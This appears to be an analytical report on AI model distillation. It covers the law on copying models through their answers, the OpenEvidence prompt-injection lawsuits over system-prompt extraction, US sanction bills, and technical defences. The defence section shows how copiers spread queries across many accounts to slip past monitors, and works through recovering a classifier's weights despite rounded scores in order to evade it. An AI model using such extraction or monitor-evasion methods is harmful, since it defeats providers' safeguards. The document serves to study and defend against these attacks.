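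In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that distillation can help keep a few companies from dominating AI. Sokhansanj objects to giving the leading companies broad new rights to stop others from learning from their models, because these companies trained on other people's writing and use their customers' data to improve their models. This is a good argument about fairness, but somebody still has to pay for new frontier models. If copying reduced profits enough that companies developed fewer of them, copiers would also have less to learn from.

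The companies that defend open models have their own commercial interests. More than 60 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter warning that "premature restrictions" on open-weight AI would stifle competition, according to eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained*. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, and CNAS notes that Microsoft's cloud service offers models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

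A copy could also help outsiders audit a model whose owner won't let them inspect it. For example, a researcher could query a bank's loan model, train a surrogate on the answers and examine which features lead to rejections. But the surrogate might have biases that the bank's model doesn't, or lack some that it does. When Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber copied image classifiers, the copies reproduced correct answers better than mistakes, which are what an auditor is looking for. The auditor would therefore need to confirm any suspected bias by querying the bank's model, and couldn't clear the bank just because the surrogate seemed fair.

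## Does the law protect a model against copying through its answers?

Suppose a company sells access to a language model but keeps its workings secret. A rival opens an account in its own name, pays the usual fees, asks a million questions and trains a competing model on the answers, although the company's terms of service forbid such training. In the US, the company has a reasonable claim for breach of contract, though it may struggle to prove its losses. Its trade secret and copyright claims are weaker. The company has a better case if the rival used false names or came back after a ban, because several laws penalise deception even where they allow copying.

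Much of this is prediction, because no published US decision deals directly with distillation, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Variant's *License to Distill* covers the possible claims in more detail. Variant is an investment firm that sees distillation as a check on the largest AI companies, so its views on unsettled points call for some caution.

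### Is a model's behaviour a trade secret?

US federal law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner must also show that somebody misappropriated it, for example by acquiring it through improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but not reverse engineering, which is studying a product to work out how it was made.

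The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets similar tests. The information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. Acquiring it is unlawful if it involves unauthorised access or copying, or other conduct contrary to honest commercial practices. The directive allows anyone to study and test a product that is available to the public. People may also test a product they lawfully possess, unless a contract or another valid legal duty bars them from acquiring the secret. A European court might therefore have to decide whether a chatbot that anyone can pay to use is "available to the public".

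A model's weights and training methods can easily meet the tests for a trade secret. But the rival in the example never sees them; it sees only the answers the company sold to it. The company would have to argue that a million answers amount to the secrets behind them, and Variant notes that no court has accepted this argument.

Beck Reed Riden sets out the company's argument that the secret is everything the model learned through expensive training, and that the company chose to offer only controlled access to it. On this view, collecting answers on a large scale is more like extracting something the company withheld than taking apart a product it sold. But manufacturers also withhold the designs of the products they sell, and the law still lets competitors work those designs out.

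The company's argument is stronger if the rival recovers the model's parameters, as Tramèr and colleagues did with logistic regression, because the rival then has the secret itself. But the rival could reply that the parameters are too easy to find out to count as a trade secret, since anyone can calculate them from about 41 paid queries. Trade secret law may therefore give the least protection to the models that are easiest to copy.

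### Can fake accounts or automated queries make copying unlawful?

The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife let the public request quotes from its database of insurance rates through a website, and the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. A US appeals court held in 2020 that this could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. The court reasoned that Compulife had invited people to request quotes by hand, and that a bot could take far more than any person could. The case went back to the lower court, which ruled for Compulife, and the appeals court upheld that ruling in 2024.

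This precedent fits distillation less well than it first appears to. Compulife's secret was its database, and each quote came from it, so enough quotes reproduced a large part of the secret, but a chatbot's answers are not pieces of its weights. Compulife's website was also meant for people, while AI companies sell programming interfaces so that customers can send automated queries. A rival who stays within the limits of a paid account is sending queries at a speed the service was built for.

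*Compulife* helps the company more if the rival used fake accounts, because US law explicitly counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Measures to detect and ban such accounts also help show that the company tried to protect its secret. But even if the company proves that the rival got the answers improperly, it must still show that they contained or revealed a trade secret.

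Beck Reed Riden considers it an open question whether breaking the terms of service is enough to make the means improper. The statute refers to a duty to maintain secrecy, which is different from a promise not to train competing models. Customers who are allowed to publish a chatbot's answers have hardly agreed to keep them secret.

The company may also struggle to prove what the rival did with the answers. The rival could say it used them only to check its own model, a normal practice that also involves sending many queries and saving the results. The company would then need the rival's internal records or some trace of its own answers in the copy, such as a watermark.

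Under US law, a start-up that builds a product on a published copy of a model can be liable if it knew or had reason to know that someone had obtained a trade secret improperly. Beck Reed Riden says it isn't clear how this rule applies to weights that anybody can download. The public accusations of 2026 may make it harder for such a start-up to say it had no reason to suspect anything. But the original developer would still have to prove the accusation and show that the copy contained a trade secret.

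The loss of protection after a leak that Oliynyk and colleagues describe depends on how widely the secret spreads. If only one rival has it, the owner can still sue that rival. Once a model's weights are public, others can lawfully learn what used to be secret.

### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

Three lawsuits by OpenEvidence, a US company that makes an AI tool for doctors, came closer than any other AI cases to testing these questions. In February 2025, it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, accusing it of using stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks (inputs written to make a model ignore its instructions) to steal OpenEvidence's trade secrets and build a copycat product.

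The main target was the system prompt, the hidden instructions for how the model should behave. According to the law firm Steptoe, the inputs included requests for the model to repeat its rules verbatim. OpenEvidence also claimed secrets in how its product handled repeated questions and weighed sources.

Pathway (2025) asked the court to dismiss OpenEvidence's case. It argued that OpenEvidence hadn't identified a trade secret, that the federal computer-misuse law didn't apply to public websites, and that OpenEvidence had no valid claim for breach of its terms. According to JD Supra, Pathway had argued in an earlier motion that prompt injection through a public interface was lawful reverse engineering.

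The court never decided the case against Pathway. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway. In October 2025, OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit but kept the right to refile it, and said it would pursue the same allegations against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). That month, OpenEvidence also settled its case against a third company, Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). OpenEvidence and Doximity, which had sued each other, settled a year later (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

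Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) describes the Pathway case as perhaps the most closely watched trade secret suit in Massachusetts. Even a judgment for OpenEvidence might have helped the company in the example only a little. A model can repeat its system prompt word for word, so extracting the prompt is much like copying a document. Distillation instead reproduces a model's skills, and the rival may never obtain any document that the owner kept secret.

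In another prominent AI case, Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its staff and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time and didn't allow xAI to amend it again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The judge found that asking a new employee about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft.

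Employees could still matter in a distillation case. Beck Reed Riden gives the example of an engineer who knows which prompts best bring out a model's abilities and takes that knowledge to a competitor. Those prompts might be a trade secret even if all the competitor's queries are lawful. A case about the prompts would be more familiar than one about the model's answers.

### Does copyright cover weights, answers or behaviour?

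The weights are the hardest of the three to use against the rival, because the rival never had a copy of them. The company would have to argue that the answers are adaptations of the weights, as a film can be an adaptation of a novel. Variant predicts that this argument would fail because training sets the weights and no person writes them. US copyright also excludes processes, systems and methods of operation, and a court might decide that weights are among these.

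The rival did copy the answers, but the US Copyright Office has repeatedly said that material generated by AI has no copyright of its own. Anthropic's terms also give customers whatever rights exist in Claude's answers. Some legal scholars argue that a person who trains a model or requests an output can be the output's author if they are involved enough. This might not help the company, because the rival requested the answers.

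A distiller most wants to reproduce a model's behaviour, but copyright protects the way a work expresses something, not what a product can do. The EU's highest court applied this distinction to software in 2012, in *SAS Institute v. World Programming*. World Programming had studied a licensed copy of SAS's statistics software and written a program that did the same things, without seeing the source code. The court held that copyright doesn't protect a program's functionality. A model that has its own weights and solves the same problems as Claude is in a similar position to World Programming's program, although the ruling didn't concern AI.

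If a court found a copyright, the rival could argue in the US that training on the answers was fair use, which permits some copying without permission. The company's best case against this argument is *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. In 2025, a court rejected the fair use defence of a start-up that had trained a competing legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' case summaries. Lawyers wrote those summaries, so Thomson Reuters had a much clearer copyright than an AI company has in its model's answers. An appeals court heard the case in June 2026 and had not ruled when Variant published its analysis that August.

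A separate US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, bans bypassing technical barriers that protect copyrighted works. In 2007, a court applied it to software that defeated CAPTCHAs on Ticketmaster's website. In an earlier case, a court found that a competitor who logged in with somebody else's password had not bypassed a technical barrier. That decision would weaken an AI company's claim against a rival that used borrowed accounts. The company would also have to show that the barrier protected a copyrighted work, and the model's answers may not qualify.

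### Are bans on training competing models enforceable?

The rival in the example agreed to a contract, so the company doesn't have to prove that the answers are secret or covered by copyright. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to reverse engineer its services or use them to train competing models. OpenAI has a similar ban. US courts routinely enforce terms that users accept by clicking a button when they sign up.

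The rival's main defence would be preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that serve the same purpose. In *X v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court applied this rule against the social media company X, which had sued a business for copying public posts. The court objected that X was using its standard terms to create a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users. An AI company is open to the same objection if it gives customers the rights to its model's answers but restricts how they use them.

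The company has a good reply, because a copyright binds everybody while a contract binds only those who agree to it. Most US courts accept this difference and let contract claims go ahead. Unlike Bright Data, which copied public web pages, the rival paid for a service. The defence is even weaker against terms that ban false identities and shared accounts, because those terms regulate how a customer gets access.

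That reply would be awkward for Anthropic, which has argued for preemption itself. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for collecting posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic moved the case to a federal court and argued that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. On 30 March 2026, the judge disagreed and sent the case back to a state court, where Anthropic has raised preemption again as a defence. Anthropic could still take the opposite position in a suit against a distiller, but the defendant would quote Anthropic's earlier argument.

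A rival accused of copying might also have a defence under competition law. A company may usually refuse to deal with a competitor, but selling to everybody on condition that they don't compete invites closer scrutiny. In 2024, a court let a case proceed against LinkedIn for allegedly offering access to its data only to companies that promised not to build competing products. The rival would have to show that the model owner's condition harms competition in the market as a whole, which would be difficult when several other companies sell similar models and some models can be downloaded.

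Even if the ban is valid, the company has to prove its losses. The rival paid for its queries, so the company would probably have to show that it lost customers to the copy. The court in *X v. Bright Data* also rejected X's contract claim over access to its website, because X hadn't shown any damage from the access itself.

The biggest gap in contract law is that the terms don't bind people who never agreed to them. Suppose an ordinary customer uses the chatbot for a year and sells the saved conversations to a rival. The customer may have broken the terms, but the rival has promised the company nothing. To hold the rival responsible, the company would need evidence that the two had worked together. Thinking Machines, the American laboratory that trained on Kimi's text, is even further removed. Even if Kimi did learn from Claude, that would not create a contract between Anthropic and Thinking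 Machines.

Variant expects AI companies to respond by offering their newest models mainly to businesses under negotiated contracts. Courts are more willing to enforce these than standard terms, and the contracts can require each business to impose the same restrictions on its own customers.

### Computer-misuse law and patents

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court has held that the law doesn't cover people who misuse access they are entitled to, so a rival with a valid account is probably safe under it even if the rival breaks the terms of service. Returning through fake accounts after a ban is much riskier, because some courts have treated access after a clear ban as unauthorised.

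To sue under this law, a company must also show a loss of at least $5,000. Some courts count only harm to the computer system, while others include the cost of investigating and preventing the intrusion. Ordinary paid queries don't damage the servers, so the company's case might depend on which view the court takes.

A patent could protect the company even against a competitor who reverse engineers its invention or develops it independently. In return, the company must publish how the invention works. A patent on a training method covers only that method, so a rival who trains a copy in a different way may not infringe it. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a US appeals court ruled that merely applying established machine-learning methods to a new kind of data isn't patentable. Patents therefore protect a particular technical advance better than they protect what a model can do.

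### US bills, sanctions and China's response

US companies have their strongest legal claims against people who use fake accounts, but the Chinese laboratories accused of copying are mostly beyond the reach of US courts. Existing US law also lacks a standard procedure for deciding who carried out a copying campaign, according to *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Several proposals would therefore have the government identify and punish copiers itself.

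The most developed is U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), known as H.R. 8283, which two Republican members of the House of Representatives introduced in April. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised use of a closed model to develop or improve another one, if the copier does any of the following:

- gets around access controls or restrictions on location
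- uses false or unauthorised credentials
- breaks terms that specifically ban training on the model's answers.

Officials could infer the purpose from the number and pattern of queries, coordination between accounts, or a match between the queries and the development of another model. The State Department would publish a list of attackers. A government committee would consider adding later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology to listed companies. The president could also freeze the US property of attackers, including those responsible for earlier campaigns.

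As introduced, the bill would go much further than contract law. A foreign company that used its real name and paid its fees could face sanctions just for breaking a ban on training. The model's owner writes that ban, so AI companies would partly decide what counts as an attack. The bill is meant for countries such as China and Russia, but its definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any other foreign company that carries out or attempts an extraction attack. It doesn't include American companies, even if they copy each other's models in the same way.

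FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill would close a loophole in the export controls on AI chips. A Chinese company without enough chips to develop a model independently can use less computing power by distilling an American one. This is a reason to restrict distillation even if it were legal under ordinary commercial law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which estimates that it would cost $35 million through 2031. The vote was 43 to 0. The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), lists passage by the full House as pending. Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed the bill, but this seems to be a mistake. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for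 Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged the government to enact it.

A second, more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models.

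The executive branch has mostly described the problem rather than punished anyone for it. According to Huxiu, the White House classified foreign adversarial distillation as a national security threat in a memorandum. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies of breaking American companies' terms of use. But by mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-model company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China again recommended penalizing "illicit extraction".

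The Entity List may not deter companies much. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025, and Anthropic says the company was still sending Claude millions of requests in the summer of 2026. Freezing property could hurt a company with large foreign operations more than one that sells mainly in China.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but didn't say what they would be. The House committees cite reports that China has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a limit would hurt American companies that build products on Chinese models, although they could keep using any weights they had already downloaded.

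### Is copying theft or fair competition?

Developers and their supporters call distillation theft because it lets a competitor benefit from a developer's investment without sharing the cost. Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, gave Johnson a rough estimate that other countries could stay six to twelve months behind the US for 5 to 10% of the spending. He worries that they could wait until American companies run out of money and then overtake them.

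Hansen also argues that if copying were harder, the US would have a longer lead over China and more time to develop its models safely. This benefit depends on American companies using the extra time to work on safety, which a ban on distillation would not require.

Critics reply that competition normally allows companies to learn from each other's products. Gizmodo points out that Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories of breaking its terms, not of anything definitively illegal. That describes Anthropic's complaint fairly, but it makes the alleged conduct seem milder than it was. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from the US think tank SCSP, objects only to deception and the evasion of access controls. By that standard, a rival that uses an honest paid account is doing something quite different from one that uses thousands of false identities.

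Critics also accuse the developers of hypocrisy. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaint beside its $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Johnson notes that American AI companies still face lawsuits from media organisations, artists and others who say the companies trained models on their work without permission or payment.

The two kinds of copying differ in ways that help both the distiller and the company whose model was distilled. A distilled model competes directly with the original, while a chatbot doesn't replace most of the books it learned from. The distiller may also have promised not to train on the answers, and the authors' complaint didn't depend on a broken promise. But it helps the distiller that AI companies probably don't have copyright in their models' answers, as the authors did in their books. The rival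 in the example also paid for what it used.

In the authors' case, the court accepted that training on books was fair use, and the settlement concerned the pirated copies. Variant similarly concludes that, in distillation, claims against fraudulent access are stronger than claims against training on the answers. A developer can consistently defend its own training on lawfully acquired books and object to fake accounts, but it is harder to defend that training while saying that nobody may train on answers they paid for.

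Companies on the other side of the dispute also want some control over their models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3's published weights requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to negotiate a separate agreement before using K3 commercially.

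## Can a firm stop the copying, or prove it afterwards?

A rival can train a model on the same detailed answers that help a chatbot's customers, such as a proof with every step explained. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and Haghifam, 2026) treats this as a contest in which the provider has to keep its answers useful while the copier concentrates on the answers most useful for training. A company can limit queries, alter its answers or look for traces of them in a rival's model. These measures can make copying slower and more expensive, but none of those tested so far reliably stops it, and some tests for copying can lead to false accusations.

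### Limits on accounts and answers

The simplest defence is to limit how many queries each account can send. But a copier with thousands of accounts, as in the campaigns of 2026, can stay under the limit on each one, so this defence depends on how well the company controls who opens accounts.

Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which copiers had exploited most often. But when it banned one account in a proxy network, another took its place. Stricter checks also make more work for the honest students and small companies these accounts are meant for.

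A company can also return less information with each answer, such as a label without a confidence score. This makes copying slower but doesn't prevent it, and Oliynyk and colleagues judged the defence unreliable because several attacks had already broken it. Honest customers lose the scores too, including those who need them, such as a hospital that uses them to decide which scans to send to a doctor.

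Another defence in the survey makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. The puzzles get harder as the customer's queries extract more information, so a copier waits longer than an ordinary customer. A copier could presumably keep the puzzles easy by spreading the queries across a thousand accounts.

### Looking for copiers among the queries

A monitor can also check whether an account's queries look unusual. One early monitor, PRADA, measures the distances between an account's queries and raises an alarm if they don't follow the bell curve expected from ordinary use. Another, SEAT, counts queries that are very similar to earlier ones and blocks the user when there are too many. Oliynyk and colleagues found that later attacks had beaten PRADA. Nobody had broken the newer monitors by 2023, but they hadn't been tested against many of the attacks. A monitor may also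 warn the firm only after the attacker has enough answers to copy the model.

These monitors check each account separately, so a thousand similar queries that would form a pattern in one account's history don't look odd when each comes from a different account.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested monitors that compare accounts with each other. Khilar took real chatbot conversations and replaced 50 of the users with copiers, who each sent no more queries than a typical user but together sent about 1,640 a week. The monitors summarised the topics of each account's queries and looked for groups of accounts whose topics had shifted together.

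Khilar tested three versions of the monitor on 17 weeks of conversations not used to design them. When copiers sent standard maths questions, the three versions caught them in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In earlier tests, monitors of single accounts had caught almost none of these campaigns. When the copiers' traffic looked more like ordinary use, the best version still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the test, but the other two caught none.

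The main difficulty is that honest users also act together. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's software may send similar requests from several accounts. A monitor can detect a copying campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive honest group that week. When Khilar simulated an honest customer testing the chatbot on a standard set of maths questions from ten accounts, the monitors raised an alarm in 87% to 100% of weeks. Khilar therefore recommends that a person review each alarm before the firm acts on it.

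If copiers behave exactly like an honest group of users, a monitor that uses only queries cannot tell them apart. Suppose the honest group appears in 20% of weeks, and the company accepts false alarms in at most 1% of weeks. If the monitor flags this behaviour with probability q, the honest group alone causes false alarms in 0.2 × q of all weeks. So q can be at most 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, and the monitor will catch the copiers at most 5% of the time.

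Forwarded customer requests may come close to this case. Moonshot's alleged relay sent only about six requests per account per day, and real customers had written them. Alibaba's largest campaign was much easier to recognise, with several hundred exchanges per account per day. Khilar notes that Anthropic could link the campaign's more than 3,500 accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt. Khilar did not simulate a relay, so it is unknown how well the monitors would detect one.

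The tests also used small populations in which copiers made up at least 14% of the accounts, whereas 50 copiers among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%. Khilar found no usable monitor for shares of 2.5% or less, so a large provider can't expect the detection rates above from queries alone. The monitors also learn what is normal from past weeks of traffic. When those weeks included part of the copying campaign, the best monitor's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%. A company therefore needs to keep an older record of traffic that it has reason to trust.

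Other information can make up for some of this. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, the monitor identified 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts, although this test also assumed that the company knew the total number. Anthropic shares technical evidence about copiers with other AI companies and cloud providers, which may help them start from a few known accounts.

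A company can also test its suspicions by slowing down a group of accounts at random times and checking whether their work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, the test took twelve weeks and caught every campaign that moved its work this way. But it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time.

Even an imperfect monitor can make copying less rewarding. Khilar trained a small language model on the answers from each campaign and tested it on school maths problems. The easily detected campaign raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points, while the best campaign that escaped every monitor raised it by 4.4. These figures come from one small model and 400 problems. A company that forwards its own customers' requests may not face the same trade-off between avoiding detection and collecting useful answers, because it already has a large supply of useful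 queries that look natural.

### Rounding and noise

Rounding the scores gives an attacker less precise equations to solve. In the earlier two-feature example, the attacker used three probabilities to work out the target's weights of 2 and −1 and its offset of −1. Suppose the target now rounds its probabilities to one decimal place.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | True probability | Rounded probability | Log-odds of rounded probability |
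|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | 0.1 | −2.20 |

The same calculation now gives b = −0.85, w₁ = 1.69 and w₂ = −1.35. This copy is inaccurate enough to make an evasion fail. The shortest route from (1, 0) to the copy's boundary ends at about (0.69, 0.24), which the target still flags.

The attacker can correct the error with more queries, because the points where the rounded score changes reveal exact probabilities. With x₂ at 0, the score changes from 0.3 to 0.4 when x₁ reaches about 0.1905. The true probability there must be 0.35, which has log-odds of −0.6190. The next change is at about 0.3997, where the probability is 0.45 and the log-odds are −0.2007. The first weight is therefore:

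w₁ = (−0.2007 + 0.6190)/(0.3997 − 0.1905) = 2.00

Repeated halving finds each of these points to four decimal places in about 14 queries. With rounding, an exact copy takes a few dozen queries instead of three.

In the original experiments on equation-solving attacks, rounding the model's outputs to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three places made the copies worse, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone. Rounding works best against attacks that need extreme precision, such as the exact recovery of a neural network's weights.

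A company can also add random noise to the scores, but an attacker may be able to average it out. If each answer has a typical error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, the average of 100 answers to the same query has a typical error of 0.01. Oliynyk and colleagues describe a defence that added noise near the decision boundary. Another team broke it with repeated queries, then proposed adding more noise when a monitor flags a possible attack. Noise near the boundary is especially unwelcome to honest customers, because they most need a reliable score in those cases.

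### Answers designed to spoil training

Some defences alter a model's scores in ways that damage a copy more than random noise would. *ADS-C* (2026) changes a classifier's scores as much as it can while keeping the same class on top. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph scores of 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for lorry. A defence of this kind might return 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. The label is still "cat", but a copy trained on these scores learns to rate "lorry" almost as highly as "cat" for that photograph.

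This reduced the copies' accuracy by 29.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.4 on the similar CIFAR-100 and 13.3 on a small version of ImageNet. However, a copier who ignored the scores and trained on the labels did much better, so the defence mainly removes the advantage of seeing the scores, which the company could also do by withholding them. The paper describes the defence as causing no loss of usefulness because the labels don't change, but it would mislead a customer who relies on the scores.

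With a language model, the provider has to alter the text itself. Antidistillation sampling favours words that would make a model trained on them worse at a task, but it is meant to keep the answer useful to a reader. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that whether this method counts as effective depends on the attacker one assumes. The researchers recommend stating how many queries the attacker can make, what data they already have and how they can use the interface. They warn that without these details, a company or regulator could get a false sense of security.

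Tests of defences often assume that a copier trains on every answer in the usual way. Allouah and colleagues tested leading defences against student models that gave more weight to the most useful answers. On two sets of maths problems, these students recovered substantially more ability than the usual tests suggested. Against them, a defence called PoE looked almost as strong as defences that need much more computation. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested only simple copiers and therefore describes its results as upper limits on the protection a company can expect.

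A company could spare most honest customers by altering only its answers to suspicious queries. The method in *Antidistillation is Cheap* does this by changing the style of the text. It relies on a separate detector, so copiers the detector misses get normal answers, and honest customers it wrongly flags may get worse ones. The paper doesn't measure that loss. It found that a capable model could rewrite the altered answers and remove much of the protection, though this adds to the copier's costs.

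### Giving different accounts the same random numbers

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so people who ask the same question usually get different answers. A copier can therefore collect many different solutions to the same problem. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence, LADS, that reduces this variety across accounts without changing the model's probabilities.

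The provider sorts queries into groups by meaning and counts how many queries each account has sent in each group. These two numbers determine the seed, from which the computer generates its random choices:

seed = secret function(group, count)

An account never gets the same seed twice, so its own answers vary as usual. But two accounts that each send their third query in the geometry group get the same seed. If their questions are worded identically, they get the same answer. If the questions are only similar, the method relies on the answers being similar too.

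In the simplest case, the model takes no prompt and each of K accounts requests T outputs. Normally the copier gets K × T different outputs, but with LADS it gets only T, each repeated K times. Learning theory gives an upper limit on how much worse a student can do on new examples than on its training examples. This limit is normally proportional to 1/√(KT), but with LADS it is proportional to 1/√T. For a copier with 50 accounts, LADS therefore makes the limit about seven times as high.

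When the queries differ, the main part of the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√(NT), where N is the number of groups the copier's queries fall into. The defence should therefore work best when N is much smaller than the number of accounts. Another part of the limit depends on how much the queries within a group differ, and more copying doesn't reduce it.

The theory assumes that the copier wants a narrow skill and that a small change in a query causes only a small change in the answer. The second assumption is doubtful for text, since one different word near the start of an answer can change everything after it. A higher upper limit on the student's error also doesn't prove that the error itself will be higher, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

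In the first experiment, Diao and colleagues copied an image generator through 50 accounts. They measured the student's pictures by FID, a score for how far a set of generated images is from real ones, where lower is better. Without the defence, the student scored 8.50. When the accounts shared all their randomness and the provider grouped every query correctly, the score rose to 29.8. At 90% for both, the score was 21.09, but at 70% it was 9.20, so the defence had little effect. The generator's 1,000 classes formed 250 groups, five times the number of accounts, so this wasn't the case in which the theory predicts the greatest benefit.

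The researchers also trained students on a large language model's answers to maths and programming questions, with ten wordings of each question. Queries in the same group shared a seed 70% of the time. The table shows the students' accuracy before training, after training on ordinary answers, and after training on answers protected by LADS.

| Test and student | Before | Ordinary answers | LADS answers | Share of the gain kept |
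|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths), Llama | 43.59% | 73.39% | 62.72% | 64% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math | 23.70% | 73.16% | 60.13% | 74% |
| MATH (harder problems), Llama | 13.54% | 28.18% | 22.47% | 61% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math | 6.20% | 32.66% | 27.57% | 81% |
| HumanEval (programming), Qwen | 56.70% | 71.95% | 65.20% | 56% |

LADS reduced every gain, but the students still gained more than half as much as they would have without it. For GSM8K, the paper's text gives smaller gains under LADS than these accuracies imply, probably by mistake.

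LADS would probably be less effective against some of the 2026 campaigns. Its effect falls as a copier's queries cover more groups, and forwarded customer requests may cover very many. Diao and colleagues also acknowledge that a copier who worked out how the provider groups queries could adapt to the defence, but they haven't measured how well LADS would work in that case.

LADS is "lossless" only for a single account. Universities that test a model through many accounts would get less varied answers, so the researchers recommend giving them separate access without LADS. Ordinary users could also notice the effect, for example if thirty pupils with new accounts pasted the same essay question into a chatbot and all received the same essay.

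### Watermarks, fingerprints and dataset tests

A company that can't prevent copying may still want to prove it. One way is to watermark its model's answers with a hidden pattern that a copy may learn. For example, a chatbot could use a secret key to mark half of the possible next words at each step, and choose marked words slightly more often. A model trained on enough of its answers may also choose those words more often.

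The owner then counts the marked words in text from the suspected copy. In 1,000 words from an unrelated model, about 500 should be marked, with a standard deviation of about 16. If the suspect's text has 560, the count is nearly four standard deviations above average, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. This probability is the p-value, and a smaller one is stronger evidence of copying.

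The owner of a classifier can instead change the answers to a few queries and later check whether a suspected copy repeats the changes. An honest customer who happens to send one of those queries gets a wrong answer.

A fingerprint uses a trait that the model already has, so it doesn't affect customers. Oliynyk and colleagues describe one made of altered images. The owner looks for alterations that fool the original model and its copies, but not models that others trained independently.

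Dataset inference, a third approach, tests whether a suspect model learned from the owner's training data. Classifiers tend to place their training examples further from the decision boundary than other examples. If a suspect model shows this pattern on the owner's secret data, the owner has some evidence of copying. But if the data are public, a model independently trained on them will also look stolen. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a study in which the test wrongly identified an independently trained model as stolen only because its training data came from the same distribution as the owner's.

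Watermarks and fingerprints don't help if the rival keeps the copy private. A copier can also try to remove a watermark by training the copy further. *A Study on Learning-based Model Extraction Attacks and Defense Methods* (Xiao, 2025) presents a watermark built into the features of a whole class instead of a few unusual inputs. It carried over to copies better than earlier watermarks and resisted the removal attacks in the study, though someone may still find a way to remove it.

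### Ten defences against different attacks

Most researchers test a defence against one or two attacks of their own choosing. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a benchmark that tested ten defences against up to three attacks each. The target was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and the copies started from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Each attack had 1,000 queries.

The first attack, SeqKD, trains the copy on the target's answers to a fixed list of questions. SODA uses the same list but also trains the copy to prefer the target's answers to its own. QEDKS starts with three questions and generates the rest by using templates and following up on earlier answers.

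Three of the defences, MMD, PRADA and SEAT, look for suspicious queries. MMD compares a batch of 50 queries with ordinary traffic. The table shows how many batches the three defences flagged.

| Detector | SeqKD batches caught | QEDKS batches caught | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

MMD and SEAT caught all the generated questions but almost none from the fixed list, because 80% of the list came from real chatbot users. SODA uses the questions from that list, so they would look just as ordinary. The false alarm rates are very uncertain because the researchers used only four honest batches, so PRADA's 25% means one false alarm in four batches.

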